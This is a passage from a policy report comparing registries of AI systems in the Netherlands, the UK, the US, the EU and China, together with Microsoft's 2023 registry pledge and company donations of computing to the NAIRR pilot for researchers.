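Some information should stay out of public entries. The same July letter gives the example of selection criteria that would help fraudsters avoid checks. A person who knew that the tax authority only checks deductions above €5,000 could claim €4,900. This risk justifies withholding the threshold, but not the existence of the system or the kinds of data it uses. In 2023, two members of parliament asked whether the register should reveal that nationality played a role in assessing visa applicants. Applicants can't change their nationality to avoid a check, so the fraud argument gives little reason to hide its role, and the public has a strong interest in knowing.

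The rewritten Microsoft commitment includes a rule to publish the number of entries withheld and the reasons, and the same rule would work here. A registry can also mark each withheld field and send the full text to a regulator.

### Updates, and what happens if nobody files

Annual updates are the simplest schedule and suit busy agencies, but they can leave an entry nearly a year out of date. The Dutch justice ministry planned two publication rounds a year, according to a letter published by the Tweede Kamer (2025). Requiring an update within 30 days of any significant change is better for residents, provided that the rules define "significant", for example as a new model, a new source of data or a new group of people affected. Every entry also needs annual confirmation, because an old date could mean either that nothing changed or that nobody checked. Agencies should register new systems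 before first using them, while there is still time to object.

Public bodies are difficult to penalise for failing to register an AI system. A fine moves public money from one budget to another. A court could annul decisions made with an unregistered system, but this would be a drastic response to missing paperwork and could harm people who had received a benefit. The most practical option is probably to refuse funding or a purchasing contract to any system without an entry number, since this prevents unregistered systems from coming into use. It wouldn't catch software that staff build themselves.

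The Dutch government has relied on persuasion. In September 2025 its state secretary rejected a legal duty for the time being, hoping that auditable standards and pressure from elected councils would work instead (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2025). The public dashboard adds mild shaming, because anyone can see that Maastricht has joined but published nothing, and that Gouda hasn't joined.

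The Dutch, British and American governments have answered these questions differently.

| | Netherlands | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Algorithms of any kind, in three categories | Tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, or deal with it directly | AI uses in general, with "high-impact" ones marked |
| Who files | Public bodies at every level | Central departments and some of their agencies | Federal agencies, except defence and intelligence |
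| Is filing compulsory? | No | Yes, as government policy | Yes, by law |
| Updates | When the body changes its entry | When the body changes its record | Every year |

### The Dutch register

The Dutch register has grown a lot, after a slow start.

| Date | Entries |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 109 |
| July 2023 | 123 |
| January 2025 | 675 |
| July 2025 | 1,034 |
| December 2025 | 1,306 |
| June 2026 | 1,450 |

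The register has grown more slowly since ministries' main deadline passed. They had promised to register their high-risk AI by the end of 2025. Public bodies added about 54 entries a month between July and December 2025, but only about 27 a month over the next five months. Many municipalities still have no entries, so the slowdown probably doesn't mean the register is nearly complete.

The Court of Audit's 2024 survey is the best outside check on completeness. It asked 70 central government organisations which AI systems they were using or had used, and found that only 5% of the 433 systems, about 22, were in the register. This somewhat overstates the gap, because many of the systems were experiments. The full Dutch version, Algemene Rekenkamer's *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), counts 120 systems in use. Even if all 22 registered systems were among those, more than 80% of the systems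 in use were missing. The organisations themselves rated 30 systems as high-risk.

Ministries' letters from 2025 show how uneven progress was:

- The justice ministry had published 3 high-risk systems and had 7 to go, according to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid (2025). It had also published 11 impactful algorithms, half of its total.
- The tax authority had 84 impactful algorithms and 35 published entries. The office that pays childcare benefits, whose errors had done so much to create demand for a register, wasn't due to finish until 2026.
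- The Netherlands Enterprise Agency, which runs business subsidies, identified 38 algorithms and published 9 of them, as a letter published by the Tweede Kamer (2025) records. With 4 earlier entries, that made 13.
- The agency that pays state pensions had published all the high-risk and impactful algorithms it knew of, plus five optional entries, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de minister van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (2025).

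The next deadline is the end of 2026, when central government bodies are due to have registered the tools they use to select people for checks. Most of these tools are impactful algorithms rather than high-risk AI, so a registry limited to high-risk AI would miss the kind of system that caused the benefits scandal.

Less is known about whether the entries are accurate. In September 2025 the state secretary said he had asked the government's internal auditor to test their quality and completeness. Checking accuracy would require comparing the entries with the systems themselves, since a complete entry can still describe an outdated version.

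### The British standard and the American inventory

The British government published its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in November 2021. Each record has two tiers, a short description for the general public and a detailed one for specialists, which is a good way to write for both. Filing was voluntary until February 2024, when the government said it would become compulsory for central departments.

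This had little effect at first. The Guardian reported in November 2024 that no Whitehall department had registered an AI system since the change. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2025) reported 33 records by January 2025 and warned that slow progress on transparency was putting public trust at risk. A 2023 National Audit Office survey of 87 government bodies had found that 37% were already using AI. The committee's evidence was about the number of records, so it doesn't show whether they were accurate. More records have appeared since, but the British experience shows that departments can go most of a year without following a rule that carries no penalty and sets them no individual deadlines.

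The United States has the largest of the three lists. In December 2020, President Trump ordered federal agencies to compile inventories of their AI uses, and Congress passed a law with a similar requirement two years later. The combined inventory listed about 710 uses in 2023. The next one, published in December 2024, listed more than 1,700, of which agencies had marked 227 as affecting people's rights or safety.

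Much of this growth reflects greater use of AI, though some reflects better reporting. In a July 2025 report, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 11 agencies listed 1,110 AI uses in 2024, up from 571 in 2023. Their listed uses of generative AI rose from 32 to 282.

The GAO examined the quality of the inventories in December 2023 and found that only 5 of the 20 agencies that had compiled one gave complete information for every use. The other 15 inventories had gaps or errors, and some listed systems that turned out not to be AI. The American case suggests that a legal duty produces entries faster than it produces complete and accurate ones. The inventories also omit some systems by design. The 2020 order excluded defence and intelligence systems, as well as AI built into common commercial products such as word processors. The exclusion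 for commercial products has become more important as cloud providers add AI assistants to office software.

In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget replaced the two labels for rights and safety with one, "high-impact". It covers AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or other significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to apply minimum practices to these uses, including testing before deployment, monitoring and a way for people to appeal. They must stop any high-impact use that doesn't comply, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver. Listing a use as high-impact therefore has real consequences, unlike listing one under the Dutch or British scheme. The rules also give agencies a strong reason to decide that a human's judgement, not the AI's output, is the principal basis for a decision.

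### Who reads registries

Few residents seem to read AI registers. The Dutch register had about 400 visitors a week in its first seven months, in a country of about 18 million people, according to the junior minister's answers to two members of parliament, *Vragen van de leden Dekker-Abdulaziz (D66) en Azarkan (DENK)* (Dekker-Abdulaziz, Azarkan and Van Huffelen, 2023). The figure excludes separate registers such as Amsterdam's, and the Dutch register contained little information at the time.

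ICTU's study from May and June 2023 is the most detailed evidence on how people use a registry. Its researchers held 43 conversations with 50 people and watched them click through the site. Twenty-seven of the 50 thought the site worked well. But many couldn't find the full list of algorithms without help, and a search for "parkeren" (parking) returned nothing, while "parkeer" worked. People with a problem usually know which organisation they are dealing with but not the name of its algorithm, so several wanted to browse by organisation or search by postcode.

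Only 4 of the study's 43 conversations were with ordinary citizens, compared with 8 each for regulators and academic specialists, so it is much better evidence about professionals than about citizens. Professionals may be the register's main audience. The state secretary wrote in 2025 that the register increasingly served governments, regulators and researchers. In *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (2026), ministers treat it as a way to map which agencies use automated risk selection. The GAO's figures on generative AI also came from agencies' inventories.

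Some evidence suggests that outside attention improves entries. In June 2023 the Dutch broadcaster NOS reported that many fields in the register were blank. By early July several organisations had filled in their entries, without this changing the algorithms themselves, and others, including the city of Utrecht, had promised to do the same.

No study appears to have counted how many complaints, corrected decisions or withdrawn systems began with someone reading a registry entry. Two well-known cases came to light in other ways. Amsterdam abandoned a model for screening welfare applications after its own pilot in 2023 showed bias. In Britain, a freedom of information request by the Public Law Project, a legal charity, revealed evidence in 2024 of bias in a system that flags benefit claims for possible fraud. A registry might have helped the charity know what to ask for, but the evidence was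 in an internal assessment.

### Whether registries are just a filing exercise

The NOS report's headline quoted a description of the Dutch register as a "wassen neus" (literally a wax nose), meaning a sham. A motion in parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2023) criticized the register because it wasn't binding, many algorithms were missing, and it gave no information about what the algorithms contained. In *Dutch Comfort* (2021), Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen had argued more broadly that the Amsterdam and Helsinki registers encouraged "ethics theater", in which governments make AI look normal and well governed while avoiding the question of whether to use it at all, particularly in welfare.

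The junior minister at the time, Alexandra van Huffelen, replied that she hadn't wanted to wait until everything was perfect. She argued that an entry at least reveals that an algorithm exists and what it is for, and that the register was one of several measures, along with a new regulator and forthcoming law. She also aimed to have every high-risk system registered during 2025. The Open State Foundation, which campaigns for open government, said in its *Algoritmetransparantie 5 sterrenmodel samenvatting* (2024) that a complete register was unattainable by that deadline, and found that agencies tend to treat transparency as a risk.

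The best reply to the critics is that filling a register forces agencies to find out what systems they have. Van Huffelen couldn't yet make this argument in July 2023, when she told parliament that nobody knew how many high-risk algorithms central government used. Two years later, the justice ministry could say that it had ten. The Netherlands Enterprise Agency had registered four algorithms before it set up a task force, which then found 38. An agency can't test or retire a system that its managers don't know about, so filling a register is useful even if no resident ever visits the website.

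Amsterdam and Microsoft described a different benefit, which was that the public would learn how these systems are used. The Open State Foundation tells the story of a homeowner, Mr de Blauw, who thinks the city has valued his house too highly. The city's website keeps leading him back to where he started, and an official says that nothing can be done. His case progresses only when he brings in the ombudsman, and even then the valuation doesn't change. He could learn from a register entry that an algorithm sets valuations, but he needs to know why it valued his house as it did.

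Telling people individually would help someone like him more. The Dutch parliament has asked the government to inform citizens whenever automated risk selection has contributed to a decision about them. Ministers agreed to mention the practice in agencies' general privacy statements by 31 December 2026, but in July they were still waiting for a policy study before deciding on individual letters. If each letter gave the relevant register entry's number, residents wouldn't have to search for the entry, and agencies could count how many objections cited one and how many of those succeeded.

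## Registries that companies must enter

Public-sector registers leave out the AI that private employers, banks and insurers use. Microsoft's 2023 commitment covered high-risk systems in general, so its registry would have included these too. The European Union has passed a law requiring companies to register many of these systems, but the database is not expected to open until the second half of 2027. China has required companies to file some algorithms since 2022, mainly to control what the public sees online. The United States has no national registry of the AI that companies use.

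### Who has to register in the EU

The EU's AI Act places most duties on the "provider" of an AI system. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines the provider as whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. "Maker" is clearer, because a cloud provider often isn't the provider in this sense.

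The European Commission's *Article 49* sets out who must enter the database:

1. Makers of high-risk systems in fields that the Act lists, including hiring, education, credit, public benefits, policing and migration. They must register before they sell the system or put it into use.
2. Makers of systems in the same fields who have concluded that their own system is not high-risk.
3. Public bodies that use a high-risk system. They select the maker's entry and register their own use of it.

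A private company that only uses a system doesn't have to register in the EU database. A job applicant will therefore be able to find out that a CV-ranking product exists and which countries its maker sells it in, but not which private employers use it. Microsoft's proposed registry, by contrast, would have covered where each system was in use.

The EU database also leaves out systems that help run critical infrastructure, such as power and water supplies, which go into national registers. Article 49 doesn't cover AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

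Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, public bodies will have an extra duty not to use any such system they find missing from the database. This should help to fill the database, because a maker that sells to governments will lose business if it doesn't register.

### What an entry contains

Annex VIII of the Act lists the fields, which depend on who is filing.

| Who files | Main contents of the entry |
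|---|---|
| Maker of a high-risk system | Contact details, product name, purpose, the data it uses and how it works, whether it is still on sale, countries, any certificate, a declaration that it meets the Act's requirements, instructions for use |
| Maker who judges its system not to be high-risk | Contact details, product name, purpose, the exemption it relies on, whether the system is still on sale |
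| Public body that uses a high-risk system | Contact details, a link to the maker's entry, summaries of its assessments of the effects on fundamental rights and, where it had to do one, on data protection |

The European Commission's *Article 71* requires most of this information to be public, easy to navigate and machine-readable. No field is specifically for error rates, but the instructions for use must state the system's accuracy, so a determined reader may find them there. The summaries from public bodies could be even more useful, because the Dutch register only encourages agencies to publish their assessments.

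The biggest omission is the name of the underlying model. Makers don't have to provide it, so officials couldn't search the database for every hiring tool built on a faulty language model. Adding one field for the model's name would fix this.

### The closed section for policing and migration

High-risk systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a section of the registry that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. These entries are also shorter. *Annex II*, from the European civil liberties monitoring group Statewatch, marks the fields that don't apply. Makers don't have to describe the data or how the system works, and police forces don't have to summarize their impact assessments.

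Keeping the selection criteria secret is reasonable, as it is with tax checks. But under the Act, the existence of each system is also secret, and the people affected, such as asylum seekers, often have few other ways to find out. Neither article requires the Commission to publish even the number of entries in the closed section. A yearly count by country and type of use would reveal little to criminals and let parliaments ask better questions.

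### Makers who say their system is not high-risk

A system in one of the listed fields is exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or rights. It must meet at least one of four conditions: it does a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, looks for patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or only prepares for an assessment. A system that profiles people is never exempt. Software that converts CVs into a standard format would probably be exempt, but software that ranks the applicants would not.

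The duty to register matters because makers decide for themselves whether their systems are exempt. Without that duty, if the maker of a CV-ranking tool wrongly decided the tool was exempt, regulators would probably learn of it only after a complaint.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed dropping this duty as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU rules. Industry largely welcomed the idea, according to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*, while civil society groups and some legislators feared an enforcement loophole. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) reports that the duty survived in the final text with simpler fields.

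The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has been in force since 27 July 2026. According to its preamble, registering AI systems that their makers think are not high-risk is "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". But the regulation deletes two fields from the registry entry: the countries where the maker sells the system and a short summary of why the maker thinks it is not high-risk.

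Losing the summary matters more. The maker of a CV tool can now enter "narrow procedural task" without summarising its assessment. The maker still has to write the full assessment before launch, and national authorities can ask for it, but a rejected applicant or a journalist can't. Dropping the summary seems to save companies very little work, because anyone who has written an assessment can summarise it in a few sentences.

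### When the duty starts

The rules on what counts as high-risk, and the main duties of makers and users, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. For the listed fields, the amendment delayed them to 2 December 2027, largely because the technical standards were late. It didn't delay Article 49, which is in a different part of the Act, so the dates are hard to reconcile.

On a literal reading, companies have therefore had to register since August 2026. Henning (2026) noted this possibility in *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards*, but also reported that the Commission would not set up the database until the second half of 2027. The opposite reading seems stronger, because the rules that classify a system as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so there is arguably nothing to register before then. In practice, companies can't register until the database exists,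 and it would be hard to punish them for failing to.

Official sources haven't cleared this up. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, lists seven milestones between 2025 and 2028, but not the opening of the database.

The delay will also leave the database incomplete after it opens. A system already on the market before 2 December 2027 stays outside the high-risk rules unless its maker significantly changes the design, and the amendment's preamble extends this to new copies of the same model. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore be used for years without being registered. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, warned in Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that this gives companies "an incentive to put things on the market" early. For systems already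 on the market that are meant for public authorities, makers and users have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

The incentive is probably weaker for AI than for most products, because makers update their software often and a significant change ends the exemption. But the Act can be read in different ways on which changes are significant, and the maker will usually be the first to judge.

### China's filings

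China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, runs separate filing schemes for algorithms and for generative AI services. Both apply to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which includes most popular apps.

China's algorithm registry started in March 2022 and mainly requires companies to notify the regulator. Within ten working days of launching a service, a company must file its name, the type of algorithm, where the algorithm is used, a security self-assessment, and a text for the public. The regulator then publishes basic details and a filing number, which the company must display. The first list, published in August 2022, had 30 algorithms, including ones from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Rules that took effect in January 2023 extended the registry to algorithms that generate text, images, audio and video. By 2025 the lists contained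 thousands of entries.

Generative AI services for the public face a stricter process that in practice requires approval before launch. Since August 2023, companies have had to submit a security assessment to the regulator's provincial office. The submission includes information on training data, lists of blocked keywords and a bank of test questions. Under a technical standard from 2024, at least 90% of the answers to a sample of these questions must be acceptable. The tests cover discrimination, privacy and political content.

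The regulator counted 302 approved services by the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025. The public list gives little more than the name of the service, the company, the province and the date. An app that uses an approved model goes through a simpler local registration, and 105 apps had registered this way by the end of 2024.

Under a notice scheme, a regulator learns what is in use but has to act afterwards if it finds a problem. Under an approval scheme, the regulator can stop a service before anyone uses it, and a missing filing number is a sign that a service may be illegal. Requiring approval makes the list more complete, but it also gives officials power over which companies can compete and what their models can write about. Companies must register in the EU database before launch, but it works as a notice scheme because nobody at the Commission has to approve the entry.

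### A list of uses or a list of models

The European Commission's FAQ on the Act says that a model is a component, which becomes an AI system only when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. The EU database lists systems and their purposes, which would help a job applicant who wants to know about a hiring tool. A registry of models would instead help an official worried about cyberattacks find out who has trained a model that can carry them out.

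The Carnegie Endowment published the best-known American proposal for a model registry, *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, in July 2023, a week before Microsoft's list. Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly argued in it that governments couldn't regulate models they didn't know about. They proposed that developers of large models disclose information about them to a government office, which would protect trade secrets, and that offering an unregistered model be illegal. Registration would be less demanding than a licence, because developers wouldn't have to prove that their models were safe.

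A confidential registry would help officials, but the public would learn almost nothing from it. It would also need a threshold, and as with the White House commitments, a small model that is dangerous in one field could fall below it. Still, the burden would be small, since only a few dozen companies train models large enough to be covered and they already have the information they would need to submit.

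President Biden's October 2023 order similarly required companies training models with more than 10^26 operations to report their plans, security measures and red-team results to the Department of Commerce. Owners of very large computing clusters, which would include the big cloud providers, had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. The reports were confidential, and the requirements ended when President Trump revoked the order. In the EU, developers still have to notify the Commission of models that pose systemic risk, and the Act requires the Commission to publish a list of them.

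American bills have also proposed registries of AI uses. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, which Senator Ron Wyden and others introduced in 2022 and again in 2023, would make larger companies assess the AI they use for critical decisions, such as hiring and lending, and report to the Federal Trade Commission. The agency would publish part of each report in a searchable repository, with information on how to contest a decision. Congress didn't pass either version.

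State laws have mostly required companies to publish information on their own websites. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require this for frontier models, and Colorado's 2024 AI law, as first enacted, required it for high-risk systems.

New York City's experience shows why a central list would be better. Since July 2023 the city has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to post the results of a bias audit online. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. They couldn't tell how many of the others had broken the law, because employers decide whether the law covers their tool and don't have to tell anyone if they decide it doesn't. The EU's duty to register exempt systems should prevent this problem for makers of AI systems, but not for private employers.

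### What became of Microsoft's pledge

The registry that Microsoft promised in July 2023 to support does not exist, but the company did publicly back a related plan. In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework for an AI law, which Congress never enacted. Developers of advanced models, and of models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, would have had to register with a new oversight body, which would also have run a public database of information on models and systems. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, praised the framework when he testified to the senators' subcommittee that month. His testimony is reasonable evidence of support, although the framework was much broader than a registry and its database would not necessarily have shown where each system was in use.

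Microsoft had offered to help with a template only as part of a "U.S. Government-led" effort. There was no federal project to create a registry, so Microsoft never had to act on its offer.

Outsiders would have trouble finding out whether Microsoft had lobbied for a registry. Federal lobbying reports list the bills and issues a company worked on and the total it spent, but not which side it took. The same entry could mean that Microsoft asked for a registry, tried to weaken one or only asked about the timetable. This is a practical reason for the clause in the rewritten commitment that would have Microsoft publish its positions.

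The pledge was also slightly at odds with Microsoft's wider policy. Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023), published two months earlier, had called for new law and a new agency for highly capable models. For applications, it argued that in many areas existing laws only needed better enforcement. A registry of high-risk systems would be a new rule for applications, so it was arguably a larger concession than the licensing regime, which Microsoft already wanted. The registry may also have been easier to offer because the federal government would have had to do most of the work.

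Microsoft will soon have to register the high-risk tools it makes, possibly including LinkedIn's recruiting products, unless it stops selling such tools in Europe or can rely on the exemption for older systems. It could publish the same entries for American readers at almost no extra cost, so it will have fewer excuses for not publishing any. These entries would still fall short of the fuller, plain-language ones it described in 2023.

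### One hiring tool under five schemes

Suppose a private bank in Dublin buys software that ranks job applicants. The vendor, a small firm, built the software on an OpenAI model rented through Microsoft's Azure. The vendor launches it in 2028, so the exemption for older systems doesn't apply. The table shows what would happen under the EU's rules, and under each of the other schemes if it applied to the same tool.

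| Scheme | Who registers | Could an applicant learn that the bank uses the tool? | What the cloud provider supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU database | The vendor | Not from the database | Information, technical access and help, under a written agreement |
| China's filings | Probably nobody for the tool, since only the bank's staff use it; the model's supplier may have to file | No | Its own filing, if it supplies the model |
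| Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly's registry | OpenAI | No | Probably proof that the model is registered |
| Algorithmic Accountability Act | The bank, and the vendor if it is large enough | Possibly, depending on what the agency published | Documents that the bank and vendor need for their assessments |
| Microsoft's 2023 proposal | Not stated | Probably, because entries describe systems "as deployed" | The template for the entry |

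A registry's coverage depends heavily on its purpose. The Chinese rules are designed mainly to control online content, so they do not cover internal hiring tools, which can seriously harm applicants but have little influence on public opinion.

In the EU, a bank that builds its own tool for ranking job applicants has to register it, because putting the system into use under its own name makes the bank the maker. The database would then show that this bank ranks applicants with AI, but not that a rival does so with an identical product it bought. A government department that bought the product would have to register its use as well. The AI Act will also require employers to tell people when they use a high-risk system to help make a decision about them, so applicants to the rival bank could learn about the tool that way. If the bank also named the product, they could look up its entry.

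If Microsoft sold the tool through LinkedIn, Microsoft would register it. The EU's AI Office would supervise it instead of a national authority, because the amendment makes the office solely responsible for very large online platforms such as LinkedIn. The office would also supervise most hiring tools that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

The vendor can fill in most of its entry without help, but it also has to attach a declaration that the tool meets the Act's requirements on accuracy, security and record-keeping. It can't honestly sign this if it knows nothing about the model. Under the amended Act, the vendor and whoever supplies the model or service have to set out in writing the information, technical access and other help that the vendor needs. For this tool, a good agreement with Microsoft would cover:

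1. the exact model and version, and OpenAI's documents on its limits;
2. known failures that matter for hiring, such as different treatment of names or gaps in employment;
3. access for the vendor to test the model before launch and after each change;
4. several months' notice before Microsoft replaces or withdraws the version, since a new one might rank the same applicants differently;
5. the logs that Microsoft keeps, and how long it keeps them.

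Microsoft may not have all of this, because OpenAI trained the model. The vendor should ask Microsoft to say which items it can't supply and to get them from OpenAI where possible.

The amendment added these duties to the list of those whose breach can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue. It also left suppliers an exception. If a customer turns a finished AI system, such as a general office assistant, into a hiring tool, the original maker normally has to hand over technical documents, explain known failures and give access for testing, unless it has clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The duty to make a written agreement, which covers models and cloud services, has no such exception. A ban on high-risk uses could leave a bank or vendor responsible for a system it can't properly document, so it should read the supplier's terms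 of use before it starts building.

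## How to give researchers computing and model access

Someone has to test a hiring tool to find out whether it treats applicants fairly, because outsiders can't learn this from a registry entry. Testing takes computing power and access to the model, and university researchers are often short of both. *US should help hospitals and universities build AI* (Klosowski, 2026) cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which found that companies produced more than 90% of the notable advanced models it tracked for 2025.

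Most academics don't need to build a frontier model, but a scientist who wants to detect disease in medical scans may lack the computing power to train even a modest one. A researcher who doubts a company's safety claims may need that company's help to check them. Microsoft's 2023 commitments addressed the first problem through NAIRR and the second through its own academic programmes for access to models.

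### Four ways to provide access

A company or government can give researchers compute credits, reserve machines for them, pay for publicly owned computers, or let them query a model through an API.

| Form of access | What a researcher can do | What it costs the giver | Usual conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute credits | Train or run any model that fits the budget | Less than face value if the machines would have stood idle, about face value if paying customers are waiting | One provider's cloud and an expiry date |
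| Dedicated hardware | Run long jobs without queueing | The rent that someone else would have paid | A fixed period, and a team that is ready to start |
| Publicly owned machines | Train models and study their internals without a company's permission | The full price of chips, buildings, power and staff | Peer review, a queue, and often a duty to publish |
| API access | Test a company's latest model as its customers see it | The running cost of each query | The company's terms of use |

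API access is the cheapest kind to provide and the most limited. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that inputs and outputs alone aren't enough for many rigorous audits. With an API, a researcher can measure how often a model gives dangerous advice, but can't examine its internal workings to find out why. Computing credits partly solve this by letting researchers run models whose weights are public, but the results may not hold for the closed models that most people use.

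Dedicated hardware suits a few large projects. Nvidia's contribution to NAIRR gave each team at least four of its DGX machines for at least a month (小泵, 2026, *NAIRR Science Program Reshapes Scientific Research, Powered by NVIDIA AI Infrastructure*). Each machine has eight GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, so each team had at least 32 GPUs, or about 23,000 GPU-hours (one GPU running for one hour) over 30 days.

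### What the companies gave to NAIRR

In 2020, Congress asked for a study of NAIRR. The study's task force reported in January 2023 that the full resource would cost about $2.6 billion over six years. President Biden's October 2023 order gave the National Science Foundation (NSF) 90 days to start a pilot. The pilot opened in January 2024 with 10 other federal agencies and 25 companies and non-profits, according to NSF's *Democratizing the future of AI R&D*. Agencies offered time on supercomputers they already had, and companies donated the rest of the resources.

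NSF lists what each partner pledged. These are the most relevant contributions:

| Donor | Pledge | Who or what it was for |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $20 million in Azure credits, plus access to models | Open to most subjects |
| Nvidia | $30 million in support, including $24 million of cloud computing | Open to most subjects |
| OpenAI | Up to $1 million in credits | Research on AI safety, evaluations and effects on society |
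| OpenAI | Up to $250,000 in model access or ChatGPT accounts | Historically Black colleges and minority-serving institutions |
| Amazon | AWS credits, with no total value | At least 20 research projects |
| Google | Notebook licences, datasets and help with competitions, with no total value | Users of its Colab, Kaggle and Data Commons services |
| Anthropic | API access to Claude | 10 researchers working on climate change |
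| Voltage Park | One million GPU-hours | Research projects in general |

Microsoft gave much more than its 2023 commitment required, since it had promised only to explore taking part. Amazon and Google had made no earlier promise about research computing, but both joined. Their pledges are harder to check than Microsoft's. Amazon could have met its pledge with 20 very small awards, and Google never stated a total, so nobody can say how much of its contribution is still outstanding.

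Even a pledge in dollars is somewhat vague, because the donor sets the price of what it gives. If Azure's prices rise, $20 million in credits buys less. Voltage Park, a cloud company that joined the pilot later, instead pledged hours on Nvidia's H100 chip, according to NSF. This kind of pledge is better because the amount of computing doesn't depend on the donor's prices, although an H100-hour also loses value as newer chips appear.

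### What $20 million of computing buys

Microsoft offered machines with Nvidia A100 GPUs to NAIRR's larger projects. Azure's list price for a machine with eight of the larger-memory A100s was about $32.77 an hour in 2024, or $4.10 per GPU. At that price, $20 million would buy about 4.9 million GPU-hours, enough to run 560 GPUs for a year. At $2 per GPU-hour, closer to what some smaller cloud companies charge, the same amount would buy 10 million GPU-hours, enough to run 1,140 GPUs for a year.

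This is a small amount by frontier AI standards. Meta reported using about 31 million GPU-hours to train its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, on H100s, which are much faster than A100s. An A100 working at 40% of its maximum speed performs about 1.25 × 10^14 operations a second, so 4.9 million hours comes to 2.2 × 10^24 operations, or about 2% of the 10^26 threshold in California's SB 53. Developers rarely publish figures for their current training runs, but the largest are probably well above that threshold, so Microsoft's whole donation would cover less than 2% of one.

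Academic projects are much smaller. In *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, a guide for applicants, Michael and Middelkoop (2025) give an example of an excellent request, in which a team asks for 50,000 GPU-hours for about 200 training runs. At $4.10 per GPU-hour, this would cost $205,000, so Microsoft's credits could have paid for almost 100 projects of that size.

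Another of their examples, a request for $16,000 of OpenAI credits to run an online service for a year, is also rated excellent despite a small arithmetic error. At the prices the team quotes, the bill would be $1,375 a month, not $1,335, or $16,500 for the year. OpenAI's $1 million for safety research would cover about 60 requests like this.

If Microsoft had divided its credits equally among the about 900 teams that NAIRR has served, each would have received about $22,000. That would pay for one eight-GPU machine for four weeks, which is enough to adapt an existing model but not to train a large one. The actual distribution was different because many teams never used Azure.

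### Who got in, and what they studied

Applicants to the NAIRR pilot write a proposal of up to three pages, which at least two reviewers assess. A committee then matches successful projects to machines. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) gives a wait of up to three months for a decision and another one to three weeks to set up access. Teams must finish within 12 months and make their results public. Small trial projects can use a faster route, with a decision in two weeks.

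A wait of almost four months is a problem for researchers studying the newest AI models, because the company may replace the model before they begin work. The same wait is tolerable for research on crop pests.

The first round supported 35 projects. FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource* quotes NSF's director at the time as saying that reviewers had approved of 50, but there weren't yet enough resources for them all. All 35 ran on public systems, 27 on machines funded by NSF and 8 on machines supported by the Department of Energy, according to the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA). The companies' donations became available in the second round.

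By early 2025, NAIRR had received more than 600 requests and approved about 350 projects. Some of the remaining requests were still under review, and NSF doesn't appear to publish the number of refusals. That number would understate the shortage anyway, because the matching committee can approve a project but give it less than its researchers requested. According to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the committee can also move a project to a different machine when the first choice is full.

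Applicants requested nearly 100 million GPU-hours in the first year, according to OpenMined's *One Year In*. Microsoft's entire donation would have covered about 5% of that at Azure's list price. The total probably overstates the need somewhat, because applicants who expect reviewers to cut their requests have a reason to ask for more.

It is also unclear how much of each company's pledge researchers used. In early 2025 the pilot's managers reported that about 80% of partners' resources were in use. This could mean researchers had used 80% of the donated computing, or that 80% of the items on offer had at least one user. Neither Microsoft nor NSF appears to have published how much Azure credit teams spent.

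Three of the donated clouds stopped being available. By September 2025, Michael and Middelkoop listed AWS, Google Cloud and Nvidia's DGX Cloud as "on pause", and Dahan and colleagues still did in January 2026. Applicants could ask for Azure throughout. The companies don't seem to have explained the pauses, which may have innocent causes. Amazon may have reached its 20 projects, and Nvidia had pledged its $30 million over only two years, according to its *US National Science Foundation Launches National AI Research Resource Pilot*. But a researcher who planned a three-year project around one of these clouds would have had to move it.

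The share of projects that concerned AI safety is also missing. NSF initially gave priority to "safe, secure and trustworthy AI". CDO Magazine reports that the first projects included work on the safety and security of language models, but also on mapping permafrost, identifying farm pests and protecting medical images. By September 2025 the pilot had six focus areas. One combined scientific discovery with "interpretability, security and trust", and none mentioned safety by name.

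NAIRR publishes each project's title, abstract and resources, so anyone could produce a reasonable estimate of how much safety research it supports in a few days. The same list would show roughly how much Azure credit it had awarded. The hard part would be deciding what counts as safety research, since a project on medical privacy fits "trustworthy AI" but has little to do with whether a frontier model is dangerous.

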